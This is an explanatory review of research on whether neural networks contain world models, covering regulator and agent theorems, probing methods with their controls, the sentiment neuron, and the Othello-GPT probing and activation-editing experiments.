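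A recurrent network carries a memory forward one token at a time. If it predicts as well as possible, then by a theorem its memory must hold everything in the past that helps to predict the future. Shai and colleagues note that the implications for transformers are much less obvious. They treated the idea that transformers also hold this information as a hypothesis, and tested it on small transformers trained on data from artificial sources.

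One source had three hidden states and produced the letters A, B and C. Any belief about which state the source is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner, and the correct beliefs for this source formed a fractal. The researchers looked for weighted sums of the network's 64 final-layer activations that would give the correct belief for each input, and these sums reproduced the fractal closely. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the weights on 20 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the fractal depended on pairing each input with its correct belief.

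A second source produced two random bits and then a third that depended on both. It had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next bit. The researchers could not find the beliefs in any single layer, but found them by combining the activations from all layers. Distances between the network's representations followed distances between the correct beliefs closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next bit.

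This is good evidence that next-token training can produce belief states, but the sources tested had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the full set of beliefs would have more dimensions than a network has, so a transformer would have to compress them. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the networks used the belief states.

In follow-up projects, Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, and Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it perfectly solved the problem with the two random bits. The activations of Goldstein's transformer did not represent the beliefs linearly. These results suggest that training tends to produce a linear representation, even though perfect prediction does not require one.

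### Must a good controller be a model?

Similar claims about systems that act are older. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator whose actions combine with the state of a system to produce an outcome. In their example, the regulator is a hunter shooting at a pheasant in flight. They counted regulation as successful if the outcomes had the lowest possible entropy, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, so a hunter who always misses does as well by this measure as one who always hits.

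They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always respond to the same state with the same action. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
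2. If several actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can just pick one of them. The result is a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state.

Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model of the system, so their claim is much weaker than their title suggests. For example, if one valve setting keeps a tank at the right level whatever flows in, a regulator that never touches the valve follows such a rule. They also acknowledge that other regulators could be equally successful without being models, but call these "unnecessarily complex".

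Li and colleagues are inspired by the idea of a model that mirrors its system, but they don't find the good regulator theorem useful for neural networks because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Training rarely finds the best possible network, and nothing makes it stop at the simplest one. The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the system's true state, whereas a language model receives only text.

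John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator observes something about the system and stores a summary before it receives its task. For example, someone might hear Ann's story in the morning and find out only in the evening whether to fetch the key, lock the front door or work out what a thief has taken.

Wentworth assumes that the regulator always makes the best possible decision and stores as little as it can. Wentworth also assumes that the possible tasks vary enough that, whenever two observations justify different beliefs about the system, the best action differs for at least one task. The regulator must then store any difference between observations that changes the justified beliefs, since it might need it later, and it stores nothing else. Its summary of the observations therefore contains exactly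 the beliefs they justify about the system.

This argument is like the Myhill–Nerode argument with tasks in place of continuations, and the limit on memory rules out the giant look-up table. The argument also supports part of the case for explicit representation, since a regulator without advance information about its task has to store information in a form it can use for every possible task. But any code meets this requirement as long as different beliefs have different codes.

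Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having a model. This result is weaker than Wentworth's, since an observer may find that interpretation useful even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to it.

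### Agents that cope with changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. They represent the environment as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and the environment. The environment then changes, for example because a variable is fixed at one value, and the agent is told what changed but gets no chance to practise. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have already had a certain treatment.

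They proved that if an agent makes the best decision after every such change, and after every random mixture of changes, its decisions almost always determine the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects the payoff. For example, suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs, and the ward has undergone one change with probability *q* and another with probability 1 − *q*. As *q* rises, the best choice may switch from one drug to the other. At the switching point, the drugs have equal expected payoffs, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. With enough mixtures, one can solve for all of these probabilities.

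If the agent falls slightly short of the best payoff, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The word "almost" excludes finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the payoff varies but not its average, and so never affects the best decision.

The theorem would show that an agent has a causal model of the kind Mitchell requires, but only under strict conditions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment in any way that matters for the payoff, which excludes tasks like moving a key or walking along a line. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this assumption.

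### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is about agents whose actions change the world. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities never change. A goal may consist of up to *n* steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

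Someone can then reconstruct the transition probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose the floor under the three-position walker is icy, so that an attempt to step right from the middle succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the walker where it is. We offer the agent a choice between two goals, each involving 20 of these attempts. It must begin with an L to choose "at most *k* successes" and with an R to choose "more than *k* successes".

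The agent can't control how many attempts succeed, so it should choose whichever goal is more likely. When *k* is 13, "more than 13" has a probability of about 0.61. When *k* is 14, "at most 14" has a probability of about 0.58. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches 14. We can recover the probability, 14/20 = 0.7, from the agent's first moves without looking inside it.

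For a transition with true probability *P*, the error in the reconstructed value is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With *P* = 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.23 for goals of 10 steps and about 0.02 for goals of 1,000 steps. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information, but they may still ignore rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the bound for goals of 100 steps is 0.015, so an agent could treat the transition as impossible.

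Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. The average error in the reconstruction was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem doesn't extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent cares only about the state immediately after its action, even perfect choices reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities. The theorem therefore depends heavily on the agent having goals that take many steps. The result for short-sighted agents doesn't settle whether the same limit applies to language models, which output probabilities and not just choices.

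*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and can't fully observe their environment, as long as the failure rate is below one half. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. After the first move, the agent can wander at random until it has made all the attempts, so only the first move requires knowledge of the probabilities. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world.

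A language model that works through long tasks is closer to these agents than one that only completes text. But to count as one, it would have to do nearly as well as possible on a wide range of long goals, and it is hard to see how anyone could check this in a domain as open as everyday life.

### What if most of the world doesn't matter?

An agent with a narrow goal may need hardly any model of its world. In an online discussion of Othello-GPT, one participant imagined a version of Othello in which a player can press a button labelled "win" on the first turn. The best strategy is to press it, which requires learning nothing about Othello. The participant also mentioned chess endgame databases, which list the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. Someone needed the rules of chess to compute the entries, but a program can play from the finished list without knowing the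 rules.

This is a sound objection to the idea that success always requires a rich world model, but it doesn't contradict the theorems, which all assume a demanding range of tasks. Wentworth's regulator has to prepare for many tasks, while the button game has only one. Predicting every legal move in ordinary Othello is also demanding, because any square could affect whether a later move is legal.

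Predicting text from many sources seems closer to preparing for many tasks than to pressing a button. But the colour of Ann's box may never affect any prediction, and facts that rarely matter will have little effect on the training penalty. Another participant replied that training usually stops before a network reaches the best strategy, so a real network might also keep parts of a model it no longer needs.

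### Where the model is, and what it looks like

The theorem about goals shows that a model can be recovered from the agent's policy, meaning all the actions it would take in response to different goals. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A vast table with the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, because someone could work out the transition probabilities from its entries. In the terms used earlier, the model would be recoverable but not necessarily readable. Finding a model in a network's activations would be a stronger result.

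The theorems support the claim that some systems must contain information about the state of their world and how it changes, if they perform extremely well on a wide enough range of predictions or tasks. They don't show that this information must be stored explicitly. A labelled database of transition probabilities could meet the conditions, and so could a network in which no single number has a meaning of its own. Whether a particular language model contains such information, and in what form, is an empirical question.

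## How can one tell whether a network contains a world model?

Suppose we want to know whether a language model represents the location of Ann's key. We could write a program that generates 10,000 short stories in which people carry keys and boxes between rooms, and that also records where each key ends up. We would then train a probe as follows:

1. Run the language model on every story and store its activations at the last token in one layer.
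2. Pair each set of activations with the correct room.
3. Train the probe on 8,000 of these pairs, so that it outputs the room from the activations alone. Only the probe's weights change, while the language model's stay fixed.
4. Test the probe on the activations from the other 2,000 stories.

A linear probe gives each room *r* a score *w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ, where *h* is the list of activations, *w*ᵣ is a list of learned multipliers and *b*ᵣ is a learned constant. It predicts the room with the highest score.

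A probe's accuracy means little without comparisons, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. If 85 per cent of the keys end up in the kitchen, a probe with 88 per cent accuracy does only slightly better than one that always answers "kitchen". Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the network may store the location in a form that this type of probe can't read. Probes are also limited to finding what the experimenter thought to look for.

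### When the probe does the work

The activations may contain the whole story in scrambled form. A large enough neural network used as a probe could then learn to unscramble the story and work out the key's location itself. The probe would score well even if the language model had only copied its input.

To measure this danger, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. There were 45 possible tags, such as "adjective" and "plural noun". For the control task, they gave each word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random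 ones.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any tags, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

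Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang substituted layers of random weights for the ELMo layers that combine information from different words. A linear probe still got 96.3 per cent of the real tags right, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 per cent for the two trained layers. Random weights scramble a word's vector but leave the word recognisable, and the word alone is often enough to guess its part of speech. However, selectivity was 31.4 for the second trained layer and only 20.6 for the random one, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising words on the trained layer.

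Belinkov notes that random tags suit facts about single words and are harder to apply to whole sentences. The key's location depends on the whole story, so probing for it requires a different control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses one for networks that track a changing state, pairing each sequence with the correct states of another sequence. Probes trained on these mismatched pairs stayed at chance, while nearly all of those trained on the correct pairs came close to 100 per cent accuracy.

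A probe might also detect only how far into a text the activations come from, which would help it predict a key's location if most keys reach the kitchen by the tenth sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling labels only among activations from the same position.

Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on random tags must be due to the probe alone. If a network makes words very easy to recognise, any probe can memorise their tags more easily.

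### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a single unit in a network whose value tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They had trained the recurrent network, which had 4,096 units, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without using any sentiment labels. When they ran it on film reviews, a cut-off on that one unit's value classified 92.30 per cent of them correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a linear classifier that used all 4,096 units.

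Transformers may represent sentiment less neatly. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a sentiment direction (a weighted sum of activations) in GPT-2 small, to which many neurons contribute. One of these neurons responds to negative words that follow a contraction of "not", such as "don't".

Is the sentiment neuron a world model? It represents only one fact about the world, but Li and colleagues use it to illustrate a definition they proposed in 2025. They break the situation down into these parts:

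| Symbol | Meaning | In the sentiment example |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | the world | reviewers and their feelings |
| *α* | observation, which turns the world into input | writing and collecting reviews |
| *X* | input | the text so far |
| *f*₁ | first part of the network | the calculations up to the activations |
| *Z* | activations | the values of all the units |
| *f*₂ | rest of the network | the final calculations |
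| *Y* | output | a prediction of the next character |
| *M* | model, a simplified picture of the world | the reviewer's sentiment |

There are two ways to get to *M*. A function *φ* describes the world directly, as when a person judges how a reviewer felt. Another function, *g*, reads *M* from the activations, in this case by looking at one unit. The activations contain a world model if the two agree for every state of the world *w*:

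*φ*(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*)))

For Ann's story, *φ* gives the room where the key is, and *g* is the probe. The equation means that after someone tells the story and the network processes it, the probe's output matches the key's actual room. Real networks make mistakes, so Li and colleagues accept approximate agreement. They add that if the match is poor, the network may be relying partly on heuristics. The definition covers only the state, not how it changes, so it captures the weaker sense of "world model".

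If *φ* and *g* could be any functions, every network would contain a world model under this definition. For example, we could let *g* multiply the third activation by the ninth, and define *φ* as the number this gives when the network reads about a given world. The equation would then always hold. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For *g*, these might be weighted sums or the values of single units, for the same reason that a probe shouldn't be too powerful. For *φ*, they suggest descriptions that a person can understand, such as "the room the key is in", though they concede that this is somewhat vague.

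### Learned, emergent and local models

A network can meet this definition trivially, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. One is that a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. For example, counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear map of relations such as that between countries and their capitals, so a network that receives these counts and represents capitals may just be passing on what was in its data.

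Physical measurements can have the same problem. Floris Takens proved that 2*n* + 1 successive measurements of one quantity are generally enough to reconstruct a system whose state consists of *n* numbers. The state of a pendulum is its position and speed, so five readings of its position are generally enough. A network that receives those readings needs to learn very little to represent the speed.

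Whether the sentiment neuron counts as learned depends on which functions of the text we consider as simple as *g*, which reads one number. If we allow only functions that read a single character, the neuron easily qualifies, because no single character of a review reveals the reviewer's mood. But an older classifier based on words and short word sequences got 91.87 per cent of the film reviews right, only 0.43 percentage points less than the neuron. With the right features, sentiment was almost as easy to read from the text as from the network. For cases like this, Li and colleagues suggest a comparison with a random network. If a simple probe fails on random activations, the trained network probably does some of the computation needed to extract the feature.

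A world model is *emergent* if a simple function can read it from the network's activations but no equally simple function can read it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must represent sentiment, so finding that representation would not be surprising. Radford and colleagues' network was trained only to predict the next character. After "The package arriv", a high probability for "e" reveals little about how the customer feels, so the sentiment neuron appears to be emergent. Other researchers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

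A *local* world model holds only for some inputs. Radford and colleagues trained a network on product reviews, then used its activations to classify Yelp reviews of businesses. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With the full training set it reached 95.22 per cent, slightly below a classifier based on common word sequences. The researchers suspected that the network had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere from product reviews. The network also did poorly at comparing the meanings of sentences from image captions, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish".

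These tests used all the units, so they don't show exactly where the sentiment neuron stops working, but they make it likely that the neuron, too, works only on some kinds of text. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. If so, a successful probe on stories about keys and boxes would be weak evidence about how the same network handles a court report.

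### Changing the activations

A network may contain information that it never uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the activations.

Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* if it affects the network's output. Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 while their network wrote reviews. At 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" and at −1, lines such as "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, which the researchers thought might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one. The neuron affects the tone but is only a partial cause of the output,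 because tone alone rarely determines the next character.

For Ann's key, suppose a probe distinguishes "kitchen" from "hall" by a weighted sum of the activations *h*, and let *u* be the list of weights, scaled to length 1. An experimenter could intervene in several ways:

- *Erase* the information by replacing *h* with *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*, which makes the weighted sum zero.
- *Shift* it by adding a multiple of *u*, so that the probe reads "hall".
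- *Patch* it by copying in activations from a story where the key really is in the hall.

If the network uses this information, it should answer "hall" after a shift or a patch. Its answers to related questions, such as which room to search, should also change, but its answer about where Ann is should stay the same. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares such edits with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. For networks that predict many steps ahead, it also requires an edit to produce the right series of later states, which is harder than changing one immediate answer.

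A successful intervention is good evidence that the edited activations affect the answer as predicted, but weaker evidence about how the network normally gets the answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods push activations to values that don't occur naturally. This may be harmless, or it may trigger a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary text.

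Some researchers therefore check that their edits stay within the normal range, as in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026). This check isn't always enough. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in networks and found that measures of distance from natural activations were poor at detecting when a right answer came through one. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units working outside their usual range, so the problem seems rare, at least in those models.

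A failed intervention is harder to interpret. The network may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere. Donnelly and Roegiest reported in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019) that removing the sentiment neuron barely affected a classifier trained on the network's activations, and that 100 random neurons could do better than the sentiment neuron. Information about sentiment was therefore spread through the network. This is consistent with the finding that the neuron affects the text, because they measured a separate classifier's accuracy, not the network's output.

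One way to deal with extra copies is to train a probe, erase the information it finds, train another on what remains, and repeat. Belinkov describes a study that did this with properties such as parts of speech, and found that removing some easily read properties did little harm to the language model's predictions. In another study, using a probe to adjust a model's activations improved its performance on a test of subject-verb agreement. So only some of the information that probes find has much effect on a network's predictions.

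Li and colleagues point out that a transformer may read and write the same world model at several layers, so an intervention may have to change more than one layer to be effective.

### Should internals or behaviour decide?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judge a network only by its output. By their definition, a network has recovered a world's rules if, from every state, it can produce all the sequences the rules allow and no others. A giant look-up table, like the one that predicts tic-tac-toe boards, could pass this test, which is one reason Li and colleagues don't define world models this way. They think the important question is often whether good performance will carry over to new situations, which depends on how a system works.

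Vafa, Chen and colleagues have evidence that probes can mislead too. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A linear probe could identify the current intersection at least 91 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network. Yet when two routes with the same destination reached the same intersection, the networks often accepted different directions from there. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes may wrongly suggest that a network is sound, meaning that it never produces a continuation the true rules forbid.

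Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that several different representations of the state may be readable from the same activations, and that an ordinary probe can't tell which one the network uses. In stories about a key, for example, one probe might read the room the key is in and another the last room mentioned, which are the same in most stories. They prefer to train a network briefly on new tasks and see whether it treats situations with the same state alike.

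This objection is strong against relying on a probe alone, but weaker against Li and colleagues' full set of conditions, which include causality. An experimenter could choose stories in which the key's room differs from the last room mentioned, edit each room separately in the activations, and see which edit changes the answer.

Behavioural tests can also be too easy. On the line with 101 positions, a predictor with no information about the walker's position predicted the next move almost as well as possible, and Vafa, Chen and colleagues describe a similar case in a version of Connect Four with very tall columns. Checking longer sequences of moves would expose such predictors. But a network that fails a stricter test might still have a good model that it doesn't use consistently, and behaviour alone can't rule this out.

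There is no agreed standard for these tests, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that different tests can lead to different conclusions. Behavioural tests are better for finding out whether a network trained on taxi routes will cope with a closed road. To find out whether a network contains a world model and uses it, we need both probes and interventions. Behavioural and internal tests are both easiest when researchers know the true state for every input, which is straightforward with a board game but rarely possible with ordinary text.

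## What did the Othello-GPT experiments find?

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. The discs are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and black moves first. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns over all the trapped discs. A player with no legal move must pass, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

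A record of a game lists only the squares that the players chose. "E3, D3" means that black played on E3 and white answered on D3. The middle of the board then looks like this:

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | white | black | |
| 4 | | white | black | |
| 5 | | white | black | |

The list mentions only two of these six discs and doesn't give the colour of any. D4, for example, started out black, but white's move trapped it between D3 and D5, so it is now white. Later moves, even on the other side of the board, may turn it over again. A person can easily tell from the list which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board, but would have to play through the whole game to find out their colours.

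### From chess to Othello

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) had already used a board game to test whether a language model tracks the state of the game. The researchers trained a transformer on 200,000 chess games, in a notation that gives each move as a starting square and an ending square. This notation let them test whether the model tracks the board by using an ordinary prompt. If a prompt ends with the starting square f1, the model should continue with a square that the piece on f1 can reach, which depends on what the piece is and what is in its way.

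The model gave a legal ending square 97.7 per cent of the time. Another version, whose training games included some labels for piece type, located pieces with 99.6 to 100 per cent accuracy. These are good behavioural results, but they don't show whether the network represents the board internally or, if it does, in what form.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined the internals of Othello-GPT. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. Three of the team, Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, later generalised the approach into the definition of a world model with the functions *φ* and *g*.

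Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per token in each layer. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Each token's vector starts out random, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5. The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network had no examples of good play to imitate.

The move the network rated most probable was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time on games it had not seen, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A second network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17 per cent of the time.

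To test whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a new network on 20 million games that excluded a quarter of the game tree, every game beginning with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the excluded games was still only 0.02 per cent. This rules out pure memorisation of move sequences, since none of the test games were in the training data. Some of the test positions may have occurred in training, because different sequences can lead to the same board. But the network's input contained only moves, so this overlap could help only if the network treated different sequences as leading to the same position, which is much of what a world model would do.

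*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) has since checked the released network and found that it predicted a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94 per cent. Accuracy dropped to 98.67 per cent directly after a pass. The move list doesn't mark passes, so the network has to infer from the position that the same player is moving twice.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answers "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. They tried linear probes and also nonlinear ones, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer. These were the lowest error rates in any layer:

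| Probe | Untrained network (%) | Trained on championship games (%) | Trained on random games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes recovered very little information about the colours of the discs. Their error rate never fell below 20 per cent, while a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time, which is half of the 47 per cent of squares that hold discs.

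The nonlinear probes were much more accurate. Their error rate fell from 11.3 per cent in the first layer to 1.7 per cent in the seventh, or about one wrong square per board, and then rose to 4.6 per cent in the last. This suggests the network computes the board state gradually over several layers. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2 per cent in the seventh layer of an untrained network, which only scrambles the moves, so the probes could not have been computing the board state by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form.

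The researchers also examined the weights that the probes had learned for each square. When they reduced these weights to points in three dimensions and joined the points for neighbouring squares, the result resembled a curved board. The same analysis of an untrained network gave a more jumbled version of the grid, so part of this pattern comes from the games rather than from what the network learned.

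### Changing one square

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed it in the activations. After the moves E3 and D3, for example, black can legally play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. If D4 were black instead of white, C4 would become illegal because it would no longer trap anything, and D2 and D6 would become legal because each would trap a white disc against D4. If the network uses its representation of the board, changing D4 from white to black in that representation should lower the probability of C4 and raise those of D2 and D6.

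To make the change, they repeatedly adjusted the activations *x* for the latest move:

*x*′ ← *x* − *α* ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

*B*′ is the desired board, with one square changed, and *p*(*x*) is the probe's probabilities for the contents of each square. *L* is the −log *p* penalty for the desired contents. The derivative shows how the penalty would change if each activation increased slightly, and *α* sets the step size. Each step moves the activations towards values that the probe decodes as *B*′. The weights of both the network and the probe stay fixed.

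Changing the activations at a single layer isn't enough, because later layers can still get information about the old board from the activations for earlier moves. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations at the fourth layer, then at each layer through the eighth as the network computed it. Starting earlier worked less well because the first layers didn't yet represent the board reliably, and starting much later left too few layers to compute new moves from the new board.

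The researchers ran the test on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. Kenneth Li's article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, gives a board with two unconnected groups of discs as an example of an unreachable one. The D4 example is also unreachable, because each side always has three discs after two moves.

For a new board with *N* legal moves, the researchers took the network's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Without any change to the activations, the network averaged 2.68 errors on the possible boards and 2.59 on the impossible ones. Changing the activations reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. Each illegal move in the top *N* displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that an average of 0.12 is about one wrong move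 in every 17 boards.

The impossible boards are the more impressive test. No legal game can reach them, so they could not have appeared in the training data, and the network could not have memorised which moves to make there. It had to apply something like the rules of Othello instead.

Li and colleagues also used these changes to find out which squares mattered to a given move. They changed one square at a time and measured how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered as well, as one would expect if it had learned some of the strategy in those games.

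As with other interventions, the optimisation might have found unnatural activations that happen to produce the right moves. A simpler edit would be more convincing, but it would require a simpler description of how the network stores the board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found such a description by relabelling the discs. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on that player's colour. The researchers therefore trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move.

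The disc on E3 shows why the old labels had hidden the pattern. It stays black throughout the first three moves:

| Moves so far | Next to move | Colour of E3 | Label of E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | white | black | yours |
| E3, D3 | black | black | mine |
| E3, D3, C4 | white | black | yours |

Suppose the network represents E3 by a number *m* that is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Over these three moves, *m* is −1, +1 and −1, although the disc never changes colour. D4 changes from black to white and back to black, but its label is always "yours" because the player who just moved turned it over each time.

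A linear probe for colour can't solve this problem even if it can also read whose turn it is. Let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe computes *am* + *bt* + *c* and checks whether the total passes a threshold:

- For the two black cases, the totals are *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which average *c*.
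- For the two white cases, the totals are *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*, which also average *c*.

The two black totals can't both be above the threshold while the two white totals are both below it, because the two pairs have the same average. A nonlinear probe can combine *m* and *t* in other ways, which would explain why it succeeded. It was partly decoding what the network represented and partly converting "mine" and "yours" into colours itself.

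With the new labels, the linear probes were 99.6 per cent accurate, or wrong on about one square in every four boards. On the same network, linear probes for black and white were 75.0 per cent accurate, and nonlinear ones 98.7 per cent. Always choosing each square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8 per cent.

This greatly weakens the objection that the probe, rather than the network, works out the state of the board, since the simpler probe gives the better result. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) found much the same, with probe accuracy of 99.4 to 99.5 per cent in the later layers on 1,000 games the probe had not seen. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the finding to networks trained on variants of the game, including networks that learned several variants at once, although probes did somewhat worse on those.

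Some of this accuracy is easy to get, because many squares are empty and many discs still belong to the player who placed them. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares the probes with predictions that ignore flipped discs and use facts such as whether a square has been played, by which player and how many moves ago. Any accuracy beyond that of these predictions has to come from information about which discs have been flipped. On this test, the evidence for a world model is strongest when the probes label discs "mine" and "yours".

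### Moving a disc by adding a vector

The linear probe also made a much simpler edit possible. To change a square's label to *d*, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of *p*_d, the probe's weights for that label on that square, to the activations in each layer:

*x*′ ← *x* + *α* *p*_d

The edit needs no optimisation. They could turn a disc over by adding the weights for "mine", or remove it by adding those for "empty". The average numbers of errors, counted in the same way as before, were:

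| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient-based edit | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a disc over | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a vector worked at least as well as the optimisation, which makes it less likely that the earlier success depended on strange activations. Removing a disc is a demanding test because an occupied square in Othello never becomes empty again.

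### How does the network work out the board?

Nanda and colleagues found parts of the process by which Othello-GPT computes the board state. In the first layer, the attention step copies information about which squares the players have chosen. A probe could tell occupied squares from empty ones with 76.8 per cent accuracy before this step and 98.9 per cent after it. Some attention heads, the units that do this copying, attend only to every other move, so each collects either "my" moves or "your" moves.

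A linear probe could also identify which discs the latest move had flipped. When the researchers edited the activations to indicate that one of these discs had not been flipped, the average number of errors fell from 1.69 without the edit to 0.49. So the network represents part of what changes on each move as well as the resulting position.

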